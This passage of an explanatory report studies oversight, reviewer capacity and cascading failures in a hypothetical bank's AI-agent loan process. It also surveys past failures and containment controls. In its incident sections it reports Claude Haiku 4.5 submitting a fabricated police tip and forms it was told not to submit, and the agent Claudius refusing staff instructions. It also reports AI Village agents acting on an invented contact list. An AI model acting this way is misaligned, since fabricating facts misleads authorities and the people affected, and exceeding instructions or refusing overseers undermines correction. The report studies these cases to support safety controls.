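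In lending, too much agreement with the AI may not be the main problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned in an earlier money game. Some participants worked alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The team told participants which model they had.

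Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use automated advice, and not as automation bias. The discriminatory model still changed the outcome, since people deciding alone had slightly favoured women, while those who used this generic model favoured men.

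Reviewers can therefore disagree often and still provide poor oversight. Suppose the orchestrator refers 100 cases each day and its recommendation is right in 90 of them. If reviewers reverse 45% of the recommendations without being able to tell good from bad, they correct four or five of the ten wrong ones and overturn about 40 of the right ones. The bank needs reviewers to reverse the incorrect recommendations, and the reversal rate doesn't measure whether they do.

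Customers can also put pressure on staff. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared how human advisers and AI models answered investors who wanted to go ahead with an investment. The human advisers endorsed 13–14% of the high-risk proposals, and between 16% and 26% of them held back warnings under pressure. The models almost never did either, but they also endorsed far fewer of the low-risk investments (44%, compared with 78% for the human advisers). The human advisers' behavior under pressure is a reason to keep the fraud agent's warning on file in the loan process, even if the person who speaks to an eager applicant feels reassured.

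### When referrals outgrow the reviewers

The ten reviewers can handle 120 referrals a day and receive 100 on average, so they can cope with ordinary random variation. If each of the 1,000 applications has an independent 10% chance of referral, more than 120 cases arrive only about once every three months. Staff absences are a bigger problem, because eight reviewers can handle just 96 cases.

A fault affects many applications in the same direction, so its effects do not average out. Suppose a new payslip format confuses the intake agent, and the share of referred applications rises from 10% to 13%:

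1,000 × 13% = 130 cases arriving each day

130 − 120 = 10 cases added to the backlog each day

After a month of 20 working days, 200 cases are waiting. That is less than two days' work for the team, but clearing the backlog takes ten working days once the bank has fixed the fault, because reviewers have time for only 20 extra cases a day.

A manager may prefer to ask each reviewer for 13 cases a day instead of 12. This cuts the average time per case from 35 minutes to 32, and the backlog stops growing. But suppose the faster pace raises the share of wrong decisions from 4% to 8%. Reviewers made 4 wrong decisions a day before the fault, and now make

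130 × 8% ≈ 10.4

If half of the 6.4 extra mistakes lead to complaints, and each complaint takes as long as three reviews, the team gains

6.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 9.6

cases' worth of extra work a day. That is almost exactly what the faster pace had saved. The complaints arrive weeks later, so at first the change looks like a success.

The doubled error rate is an assumption, and the evidence on whether time pressure increases errors is mixed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists working under a time limit did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. A bank that hurries its staff could see the same number of mistakes, but with larger sums at stake.

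By the end of 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions, many of them months old, according to a consent order from New York State's financial regulator (NYDFS, 2023). Coinbase hired over 1,000 outside contractors to clear them. The legal news service JD Supra reports that an audit firm then examined a batch of about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, and more than half failed the quality check. At one contractor, 96% of the sampled alerts failed. Hurry was probably only part of the cause, since the regulator also found that Coinbase supervised the contractors too little. No AI orchestrator was involved, but the same thing could happen to any firm whose software produces cases faster than people can review them.

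Reid and colleagues count oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the failures of multi-agent systems. In the loan process, the fault that creates the extra referrals also makes each referral harder to judge, because the reviewers see more misread payslips. A cap on referrals would protect the reviewers' time, but the bank would still have to decide what happens to the cases above the cap.

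### When nobody can take over

Banks often count on staff to take over if the agents stop. But ten reviewers at the invented bank could process only 120 of the 1,000 applications that arrive each day, even if a full application took no longer than a referral. Most loan applications can wait until the orchestrator is running again, but a customer who reports a stolen identity needs help sooner. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which work its staff would do by hand.

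A fault can also lead a bank to cut staff it needs. When the orchestrator wrongly averaged away doubtful fraud scores, referrals fell from 100 a day to 60. A manager who took this for an improvement might keep only six reviewers, who can handle 72 cases a day. Once someone fixed the fault, referrals would return to 100 a day and the backlog would grow by 28 cases a day.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse a cut of this kind in 2025. In June it introduced an AI voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with the bot, as American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported. The bank argued that the bot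 had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The union's members disagreed. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, they described rising call volumes, with managers offering overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank agreed to let the 45 employees stay. It apologised to them and told Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

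The bank's statement did not mention call volumes. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review, reported that the bank had been forced to concede that calls had risen. Neither side described an outage or a fault in the bot, and calls can rise for reasons unrelated to it. The bank misjudged how many people it still needed, and it could correct this quickly only because those people had not yet left.

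The bank has since automated much more. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without staff, and an outsourcing company had reportedly cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's chat service, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. If staff normally handle just over a tenth of conversations, a chatbot outage would send them eight or nine times their usual number.

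Reviewers can lose skills even if a bank keeps enough of them. Those who see only prepared files get little practice at calculating affordability from raw bank statements. They may be slow at it in an outage and may become worse at spotting an agent's mistakes. Research on the second risk is mixed. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI estimate, but in the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers' years of experience made little difference to their accuracy. A bank could protect both skills by having each reviewer complete a few applications by hand every month.

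### When reviewers do stop errors

Automation bias seems weaker when people know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that had looked for it, of which nine found it and four did not. In those four, experts performed tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The few that found the bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker effects. There are too few studies to separate the effect of expertise from that of motivation, but a loan reviewer would normally have both.

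Training or selection may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI system gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's (logistic regression coefficient −0.937). The analysis controlled for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds, but not for every other difference between the groups.

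For the loan process, these results support a screen that shows the original evidence first. The reviewer would see the payslip, the application form and the salary payments next to the £2,300 in the case file, and would enter an income before seeing the recommendation. The recommendation would still have some influence, as it did on the pathologists, who had also judged each image alone first. But if the two figures differed, the reviewer would have a reason to stop. Correcting the figure in the case file should also take no more effort than accepting it.

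Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they lacked this feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Guidance matters because many participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer who believes the bank mainly wants a short queue may approve a case despite doubts.

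Mills argues that a firm that says a person is "in the loop" should also specify what that person has to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and where they can escalate it. Senior managers remain legally responsible for the process, so they have their own reasons to want these details in writing.

Even an excellent reviewer cannot help with a case that never arrives. The orchestrator did not refer the nurse's application, and the only way for a person to find such errors is to check some of the 900 automatic decisions. The reviewers' spare time allows for 20 random checks a day. If a misread payslip format affects 5% of applications, the chance that at least one affected case is in the sample is

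1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

in one day and 95% within three days. A reviewer who compares the payslip with the case file should then spot the problem.

But the same people handle both these checks and the referrals. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that fraud managers count the checks against the same capacity limit as referrals, because each check takes a reviewer's time now but is useful only once the true outcome is known. When the payslip fault raises referrals to 130 a day, they use up the 20 spare places. A team under pressure will probably drop the random checks first, when they would be most likely to reveal the fault.

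In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium observed that firms rely widely on having a person in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested that firms also rehearse bad outcomes in simulated exercises, including how a system responds to unexpected data. In such an exercise, the invented bank could send the team 130 referrals a day for a week and measure how many planted errors the reviewers still catch on the last day.

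## What past failures of automated operations show

Automated operations failed in costly ways long before firms had AI agents, and some of these failures are documented minute by minute. Of the four cases below, two involved conventional software, one a fixed rule for calculating income, and one a single AI agent. None involved an orchestrator running a customer process, so each comparison with the invented bank has limits.

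### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The router followed fixed rules, but its role was like an orchestrator's.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't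 retest the code. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old code on.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customer orders as complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

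Knight could have found the mistake before trading began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed as soon as the market opened that one account was building up huge holdings of shares. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these trades came from.

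Knight's staff made the failure worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old code too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The faulty trades helped push the prices of 37 stocks up or down by more than 10%, which gave some other investors worse prices and some better ones.

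Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing the system involved without asking whether others could also send wrong orders.

An orchestrator could fail the same way the router did. Suppose the invented bank replaces its affordability agent but leaves the old one on the orchestrator's list of tools. If an update reuses the old agent's name for something else, any server that misses the update will still call the old agent. Withdrawing the update, the obvious first response, would spread the error to every server.

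The bank's orchestrator would act more slowly than Knight's trading system. If the bank's 1,000 daily applications arrive evenly over eight hours, the orchestrator handles about 94 in 45 minutes. The bank would have more time to react, but it might also take longer to notice a fault. Knight's losses appeared in its own accounts within minutes, whereas the nurse's wrongful refusal costs the bank only the profit on a loan it never made. A fault may also be harder to reproduce, because an orchestrator may treat two similar files differently, while Knight's old code did the same thing every time.

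### One income rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. The first fault was income averaging. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but Robodebt took the tax office's figure for the whole year and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

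Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then studies for six months and receives a benefit. She correctly reports no income while she is studying. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden earnings and to owe money. An expert who reported to the commission explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that the method assumed stable earnings all year. This was especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

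Before Robodebt, a mismatch between welfare and tax records was only a reason for a compliance officer to review the file, according to an account on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry published by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, shows that under Robodebt, averaged income could be the sole basis for a debt.

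Without a routine review, the number of officers no longer limited the number of cases. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about 92,000 people a year, more than four times the earlier number of reviews, not counting people it assessed without raising an unlawful debt. The average debt was about A$4,300.

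Later steps treated the debt as established. Former recipients had to agree to repay it, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors. The government could also take their tax refunds. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission.

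The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Oversight bodies held several inquiries, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, five years after the legal advice.

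The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission as calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The invented bank could make a similar mistake with self-employed applicants. Suppose the orchestrator tells the affordability agent to average two years' profits. This gives a sensible answer for a steady business, but if an applicant's business collapsed six months ago, the average hides the collapse and the bank approves a loan the applicant cannot repay. Every later step would work as intended, and the error would affect every applicant in the same position.

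Robodebt also shows that slow human work can limit harm, even when nobody planned it as a safeguard. If an officer has to open each file, a bad rule can affect only the files that officers have time to open. The bank's process makes 900 decisions a day without that limit.

People chose Robodebt's rule and kept using it despite warnings, so better monitoring alone would not have been enough to end it sooner. Lawyers and tribunals could challenge the rule because it was explicit. An orchestrator, however, can adopt a shortcut that nobody has written down, and the bank might discover it only by comparing hundreds of decisions.

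### How the AWS outage outlasted its cause

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with an empty entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the network addresses computers use to find one another. The entry belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the empty entry to two copies of a program that updates the addresses. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use. By the time it finished, the other copy had installed a much newer list, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, leaving no addresses. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

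The table shows the main events in British time, eight hours ahead of the Pacific time that AWS uses.

| Time on 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:48 a.m. | New connections to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region fail |
| 8:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 10:25 a.m. | They restore the addresses, but AWS still cannot start new virtual servers |
| 12:14 p.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting the overloaded software that manages the servers |
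| 1:28 p.m. | Some new servers start, but delays in setting up their network connections follow |
| 5:36 p.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing working equipment |
| 10:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers found the first fault in 50 minutes and corrected it in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Engineers spent most of that time on problems the outage had left behind.

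The worst of these problems began in the software AWS uses to confirm every few minutes that it still controls each physical server. The software needs DynamoDB to do this, so the confirmations gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many confirmations at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Retries had the same effect on the overloaded model server in Zhang and Wang's experiment. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state.

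A safeguard then made matters worse. AWS regularly tests equipment and removes anything that fails from service. Some new servers failed the tests only because their network settings had not yet arrived, so the safeguard repeatedly removed and restored working equipment. Engineers recovered capacity by switching the safeguard off.

A second safeguard failed for a different reason. The website where customers report problems moved to another region as planned, but a component that supplied account details began returning invalid answers. AWS had designed the site to ignore this component if it failed to respond, but had not allowed for invalid answers. Customers could not open a support case for nearly three hours.

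Companies that use Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre software, had problems with calls and chats on and off for more than 13 hours. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some call-centre staff could not sign in. AWS's summary lists the services that failed but not their customers, so it doesn't show which banks were affected. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

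Both the slow recovery and the outdated check have parallels in the loan process. Suppose an outage stops the orchestrator for one working day while 1,000 applications wait. The next day it processes 2,000 and refers 200 of them. The reviewers can handle 120 a day, so 80 are left over. They have room for only 20 extra cases a day, so they need four more days to catch up.

The orchestrator could also rely on an outdated check. It might run the fraud check on Monday, wait for a missing payslip and approve the loan on Thursday, even though a fraud warning had arrived on Wednesday. Repeating the fraud check just before the decision would prevent this.

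The AWS outage mostly stopped work, so it is a poor guide to silent failures. AWS's engineers could also inspect and restart every affected part, while a bank that rents its model and computing has to wait for its suppliers to do this.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test on real websites in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed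 Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The first fault was partly in the instructions. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Anthropic reads the record as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the police would have received the same false statement either way.

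The tip went no further than a spam folder. The police have not explained why it was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether a similar message would be stopped again. As a second barrier, staff assess every tip before investigators follow it up, according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police, who had not known about it until then, called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic had started reviewing records of its tests in July, after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A record of the tip thus existed for ten weeks before anyone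 found it.

After the discovery, Anthropic ended the test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, the police told Hindustan Times (*Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and describes the real-world impact of all the reported cases as minimal. The police accepted that their safeguards had limited the effect, but said this did not make the fabrication any less serious.

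Another test in the same report is closer to the loan process. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in forms but stop before finally submitting them. It submitted several anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The bank's orchestrator could make the same mistake by sending a refusal letter that it thought was a draft awaiting approval. An instruction to wait for approval would not prevent this, but a letter system that cannot send anything without a reviewer's code would.

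The delay would matter more at a bank. A 72-day period has about 51 working days, in which the hypothetical bank makes about 46,000 automatic decisions. If a fault affected 1% of them, about 460 customers would receive a wrong answer before anyone found the fault, even though the bank had a record of every case.

The false tip was not a cascading failure, because no other agent used it. The police also had good reason to be cautious about an anonymous message from a public form, whereas a specialist agent usually has no such reason to doubt the orchestrator. If the orchestrator invents a fact about an applicant, the next agent is more likely to use it than dismiss it.

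### Why orchestrator failures may stay out of public view

An earlier Anthropic experiment was structured more like the loan process. An agent called Claudius ran a vending-machine business in the company's offices, with a second AI, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* describes how Claudius closed the business after ten days without a sale, noticed that it was still paying a $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Staff monitored everything the agent sent out, so the message never left the company. When they told Claudius to carry on as usual, it refused.

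The staff stopped the error at the last step, and BGR does not describe it spreading from one AI to the other. This kind of monitoring works for a small shop, but the bank's ten reviewers could not read 900 decision letters a day and also handle their referrals.

The public could easily miss a full cascade, in which an orchestrator's error passed through several agents and staff to a bank's customers. Few firms have a process in which such a cascade could happen, since the Bank of England's survey found hardly any firms whose agents act with limited human involvement.

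The effects would also look like ordinary business. The nurse receives a letter saying her income is too low, and she cannot know that other applicants with the same kind of payslip received one too. If she complains, the bank may correct her income and close the case without looking for others. Staff might record the cause as a poor scan, a supplier's fault or a reviewer's mistake, without mentioning the orchestrator.

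Even a bank that understands what happened has reasons to keep quiet, including compensation claims and the risk of showing criminals a weakness. Anthropic left out the names of most organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The US government announced the same day that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Notifying them does not necessarily make an incident public.

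The cases that become public are therefore unusual. Knight's trades disrupted a stock market, Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people, and the AWS outage interrupted services that people use every day. The false tip is public because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found. A few hundred wrong loan decisions might never attract that kind of attention.

A simple calculation shows how little a quiet year would prove. Suppose ten firms run customer processes through an orchestrator, each has a serious cascade every two years on average, and one in ten of these becomes public. The expected number of public cases is

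10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year

If the cases occur independently, the chance of a year with none is e^(−0.5), or 61%, even though about five serious cascades happen in an average year.

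## Limiting how far a failure can spread

A bank can contain a failure at many points between receiving an application and releasing the money. The table lists the main controls in roughly the order they apply. "Experiments" means researchers have measured a benefit, although not in a working loan process. "Judgement" means the control is based on engineering reasoning or experience with other software.

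| Control | Failure it limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | The orchestrator skips a check or picks a wrong route | Judgement |
| Structured hand-off | Missing or doubtful information looks complete | Experiments |
| Check against the source | A wrong fact enters the case file | Experiments |
| Final check against the request | The decision ignores something the customer asked for | Experiments |
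| Least permissions | An agent acts beyond its task | Judgement |
| Separate capacity | One product's overload stops another | Judgement |
| Limits on retries and referrals | Extra work overwhelms servers or staff | Experiments for retries, judgement for referrals |
| Circuit breaker | The same error affects many customers | Calculation and judgement |
| Delay | An action becomes final before anyone notices the error | Judgement |
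| Rollback and compensation | Wrong records and decisions stay in place | A few demonstrations |
| Manual fallback | Urgent work stops with the agents | Judgement |

Reid and colleagues describe most of these controls in an August 2026 study from Australia's Gradient Institute. They present them as options that "could in principle" address a failure, and leave each organisation to weigh the cost against the harm.

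### Fixed steps

When the orchestrator left the identity and fraud check out of its plan for existing customers, nothing in the process required it. An ordinary program could run the check for every application and reject any decision that arrives without a result. The orchestrator could still add steps, for example to handle a tax return in place of payslips, but it could not remove the check.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to ask first whether a task needs an agent. Many firms already restrict their customer-facing agents. In the systems that industry representatives described to the team, one agent typically forwards the whole original message to a specialist, so little can get lost.

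Fixed rules make the system less flexible. The bank pays for the fraud check even when an application is certain to be rejected for another reason, and more of the unusual cases have to wait for staff. A fixed rule can also be wrong for everyone it covers, as Australia's income averaging was, but a tester can at least find and read it.

### A hand-off with required fields

A structured hand-off replaces free text, such as the intake agent's lost note about the nurse's payslip, with a form. This is the part of the form that covers her income:

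| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Basic pay | £2,300 a month after tax |
| Source | Payslip, first line |
| Certainty of the reading | High |
| Other regular pay | *Empty* |
| Reason for the gap | Second amount is hard to read |
| Total monthly income | *Empty* |
| Income stated by the customer | £3,200 |
| Status | Stop: no credit score, affordability check or decision |
| What would lift the stop | A readable figure for other regular pay |
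| Who can supply it | The customer, or a reviewer with the bank statements |

The intake agent cannot enter the basic pay as the total, because an ordinary program calculates the total from the two kinds of pay. If either amount is missing, the program cannot calculate the total and does not release the case to the credit-score agent. The orchestrator asks the nurse for a clearer payslip, the intake agent reads the missing £900, and the bank approves the loan on the correct total of £3,200.

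The form needs separate options for "none" and "unknown". If it accepted only numbers, the agent might enter zero for an unknown value to complete the form, and the seed error would still pass through.

The source field lets a later agent tell a documented fact from a guess. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that a free-form summary does not. Reid and colleagues describe an extreme case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was none.

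Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how much required fields help. In their invented office tasks, a reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked a necessary approval. The model then wrote a hand-off, and a separate agent chose an action after reading it. The team took 64 of these hand-offs, most of which had weakened the warning, and tested them again with correct fields added:

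| Hand-off | Agent recognised the obstacle | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| With stop status, missing condition, person responsible and safe alternative | 99.2% | 0% |
| Without the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Without any one of the other three | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |

An explicit stop was the most important field, so the nurse's form has one. Telling the last agent to check its authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it didn't change the hand-offs, so any other agent that read them would still receive the weakened warning.

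The researchers supplied the correct entries in this experiment, but an intake agent has to complete the form itself and can enter a wrong figure. *AgentAsk* (2025) classified 824 hand-off errors and found that 29.1% were gaps in the data, which an empty field can reveal. Another 36.8% involved corrupted information, such as a wrong intermediate result, which a required field does not detect.

Structured hand-offs also take time and money. Barrak found that a three-agent chain using them cost two to three times as much as simple single-model set-ups. In the slower cases it took 20–25 seconds, compared with about two seconds for a single model, though part of the difference came from running three agents. The delay hardly matters for a loan, but unnecessary stops could overload the reviewers. If 3% of applications had a gap that only staff could fill, the 30 extra referrals a day would exceed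 the reviewers' 20 spare places. The bank should therefore require only fields that can change the decision, and ask the customer for missing information before referring an application to staff.

### Checks against the source and the request

If the intake agent had overlooked the second amount, it would have entered "none" for other pay and produced a complete form with the wrong total. A program could still compare that total with the salary payments on her bank statements and stop the case if the two differed by more than, say, 5%.

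Singh and Pawar's experiments and those in *OrchestraBench* support comparing a result with a trusted source. This check sometimes raises false alarms, because overtime, a bonus or a new job can also make one month's pay differ from the next.

A second comparison, made just before the decision, is between the proposed outcome and the original request. Suppose a customer wants a loan "only if I can repay early without a fee", but the orchestrator's summary omits the condition and the bank offers her a cheaper loan that has such a fee. Her income, credit score and affordability result are all correct, so only this comparison would reveal the mistake.

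*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind on artificial tasks. The orchestrator copied each requirement word for word from the request and translated it into a rule that a program could test. For the loan, the rule would be that the early repayment fee equals zero. The program discarded any requirement whose quotation did not appear in the request, then compared the final decision with the remaining rules. If a decision broke a rule, the agents had one chance to repair it before the system gave up. With a small Qwen model, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model that checked the same decisions caught 59.0%.

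All such checks may share the faults of what they check, even when they use a different base model. Ordinary code avoids some of these faults but still depends on its inputs. When Chen and colleagues gave the program a perfect list of requirements, no harmful decisions remained, so the errors it had missed came from the orchestrator's own list. A check therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the orchestrator, as well as separate code.

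Strict checks also reject good work. Chen and colleagues tried a version with more tests, including one for incomplete lists. It refused 45.8% of harmless requests with the Qwen model, and 11.1% and 22.2% with two others. Many of the refused requests would have failed anyway, since the share completed correctly fell by only 8.3, 2.8 and 0 percentage points respectively. But if the bank referred every refused case to staff, even the lowest rate, 11.1%, would add 111 cases a day.

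### Least permissions

An agent can spread an error only as far as its permissions allow. Under the principle of least permissions, each agent has access only to what its current task needs. The intake agent could write to the case file but not to the customer's permanent record, so the nurse's £2,300 would not reach her overdraft review or mortgage estimate. The fraud agent could recommend clearing a fraud warning, but the system would require a reviewer's code to clear it.

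Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates work, and checking that authority again at every sensitive action. In their example, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. They also suggest limiting how long agents can run and how many can run at once, which would contain agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

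Someone has to define these permissions for every task, and one forgotten permission can block a legitimate application. Extra checks also make the bank more dependent on the permission service, so it has to plan for that service failing too.

### Separate capacity and limits on extra work

Products often share the same computing capacity. Suppose the model provider allows the bank 600 requests a minute. Loans normally use 300, card disputes 100 and reports of stolen identity 50. A fault then makes the orchestrator send each loan request four times, and total demand rises to 1,350. If the provider accepts requests at random, only about 44% of reports of stolen identity get through, the same share as for loans and card disputes.

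The bank could instead reserve capacity for 400 loan requests a minute, 130 for card disputes and 70 for stolen identities. The loan service would still fail, but the other two would continue. Engineers call this a bulkhead, after the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. The drawback is idle capacity. If genuine loan demand rose to 450 requests a minute in a busy hour, 50 would have to wait each minute while capacity for 50 reserved for the other services went unused.

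Limiting retries reduces the overload itself, as Zhang and Wang's server experiment showed. It also matters when a request changes something outside the agent. If the orchestrator tells the payment system to release £10,000 and the confirmation gets lost, sending the instruction again may give the customer £20,000. Wang and colleagues note that a retry is safe only if the first attempt can be shown not to have happened, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiver removes duplicates. A unique reference number for each loan lets the payment system recognise the second instruction as a duplicate.

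A limit on referrals protects the reviewers, but the orchestrator must not decide the excess cases itself, because it referred them for a reason. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When referrals exceed it, they suggest slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding staff. If the payslip fault raises the referral rate to 13%, the bank can process 923 applications a day without exceeding 120 referrals. The other 77 customers wait, and the backlog grows until the bank fixes the fault or finds more reviewers.

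### The circuit breaker

None of these controls will catch every error, so the bank also needs a way to notice when the same error affects many customers. A circuit breaker for wrongful refusals would work as follows:

1. **Measure.** Count the automatic refusals among the day's 1,000 applications. The normal number is 300, or 30%.
2. **Compare.** Check the count against a limit that the bank chose in advance.
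3. **Stop.** If the count is above the limit, hold all refusals and alert a named member of staff.
4. **Test.** After a repair, run a few cases and have staff check the results by hand.
5. **Resume.** If the results are right, restart with a small share of applications and increase it gradually. If not, stop again.

The limit has to allow for chance. If each application independently has a 30% chance of refusal, the standard deviation, which measures the typical daily variation, is

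√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5

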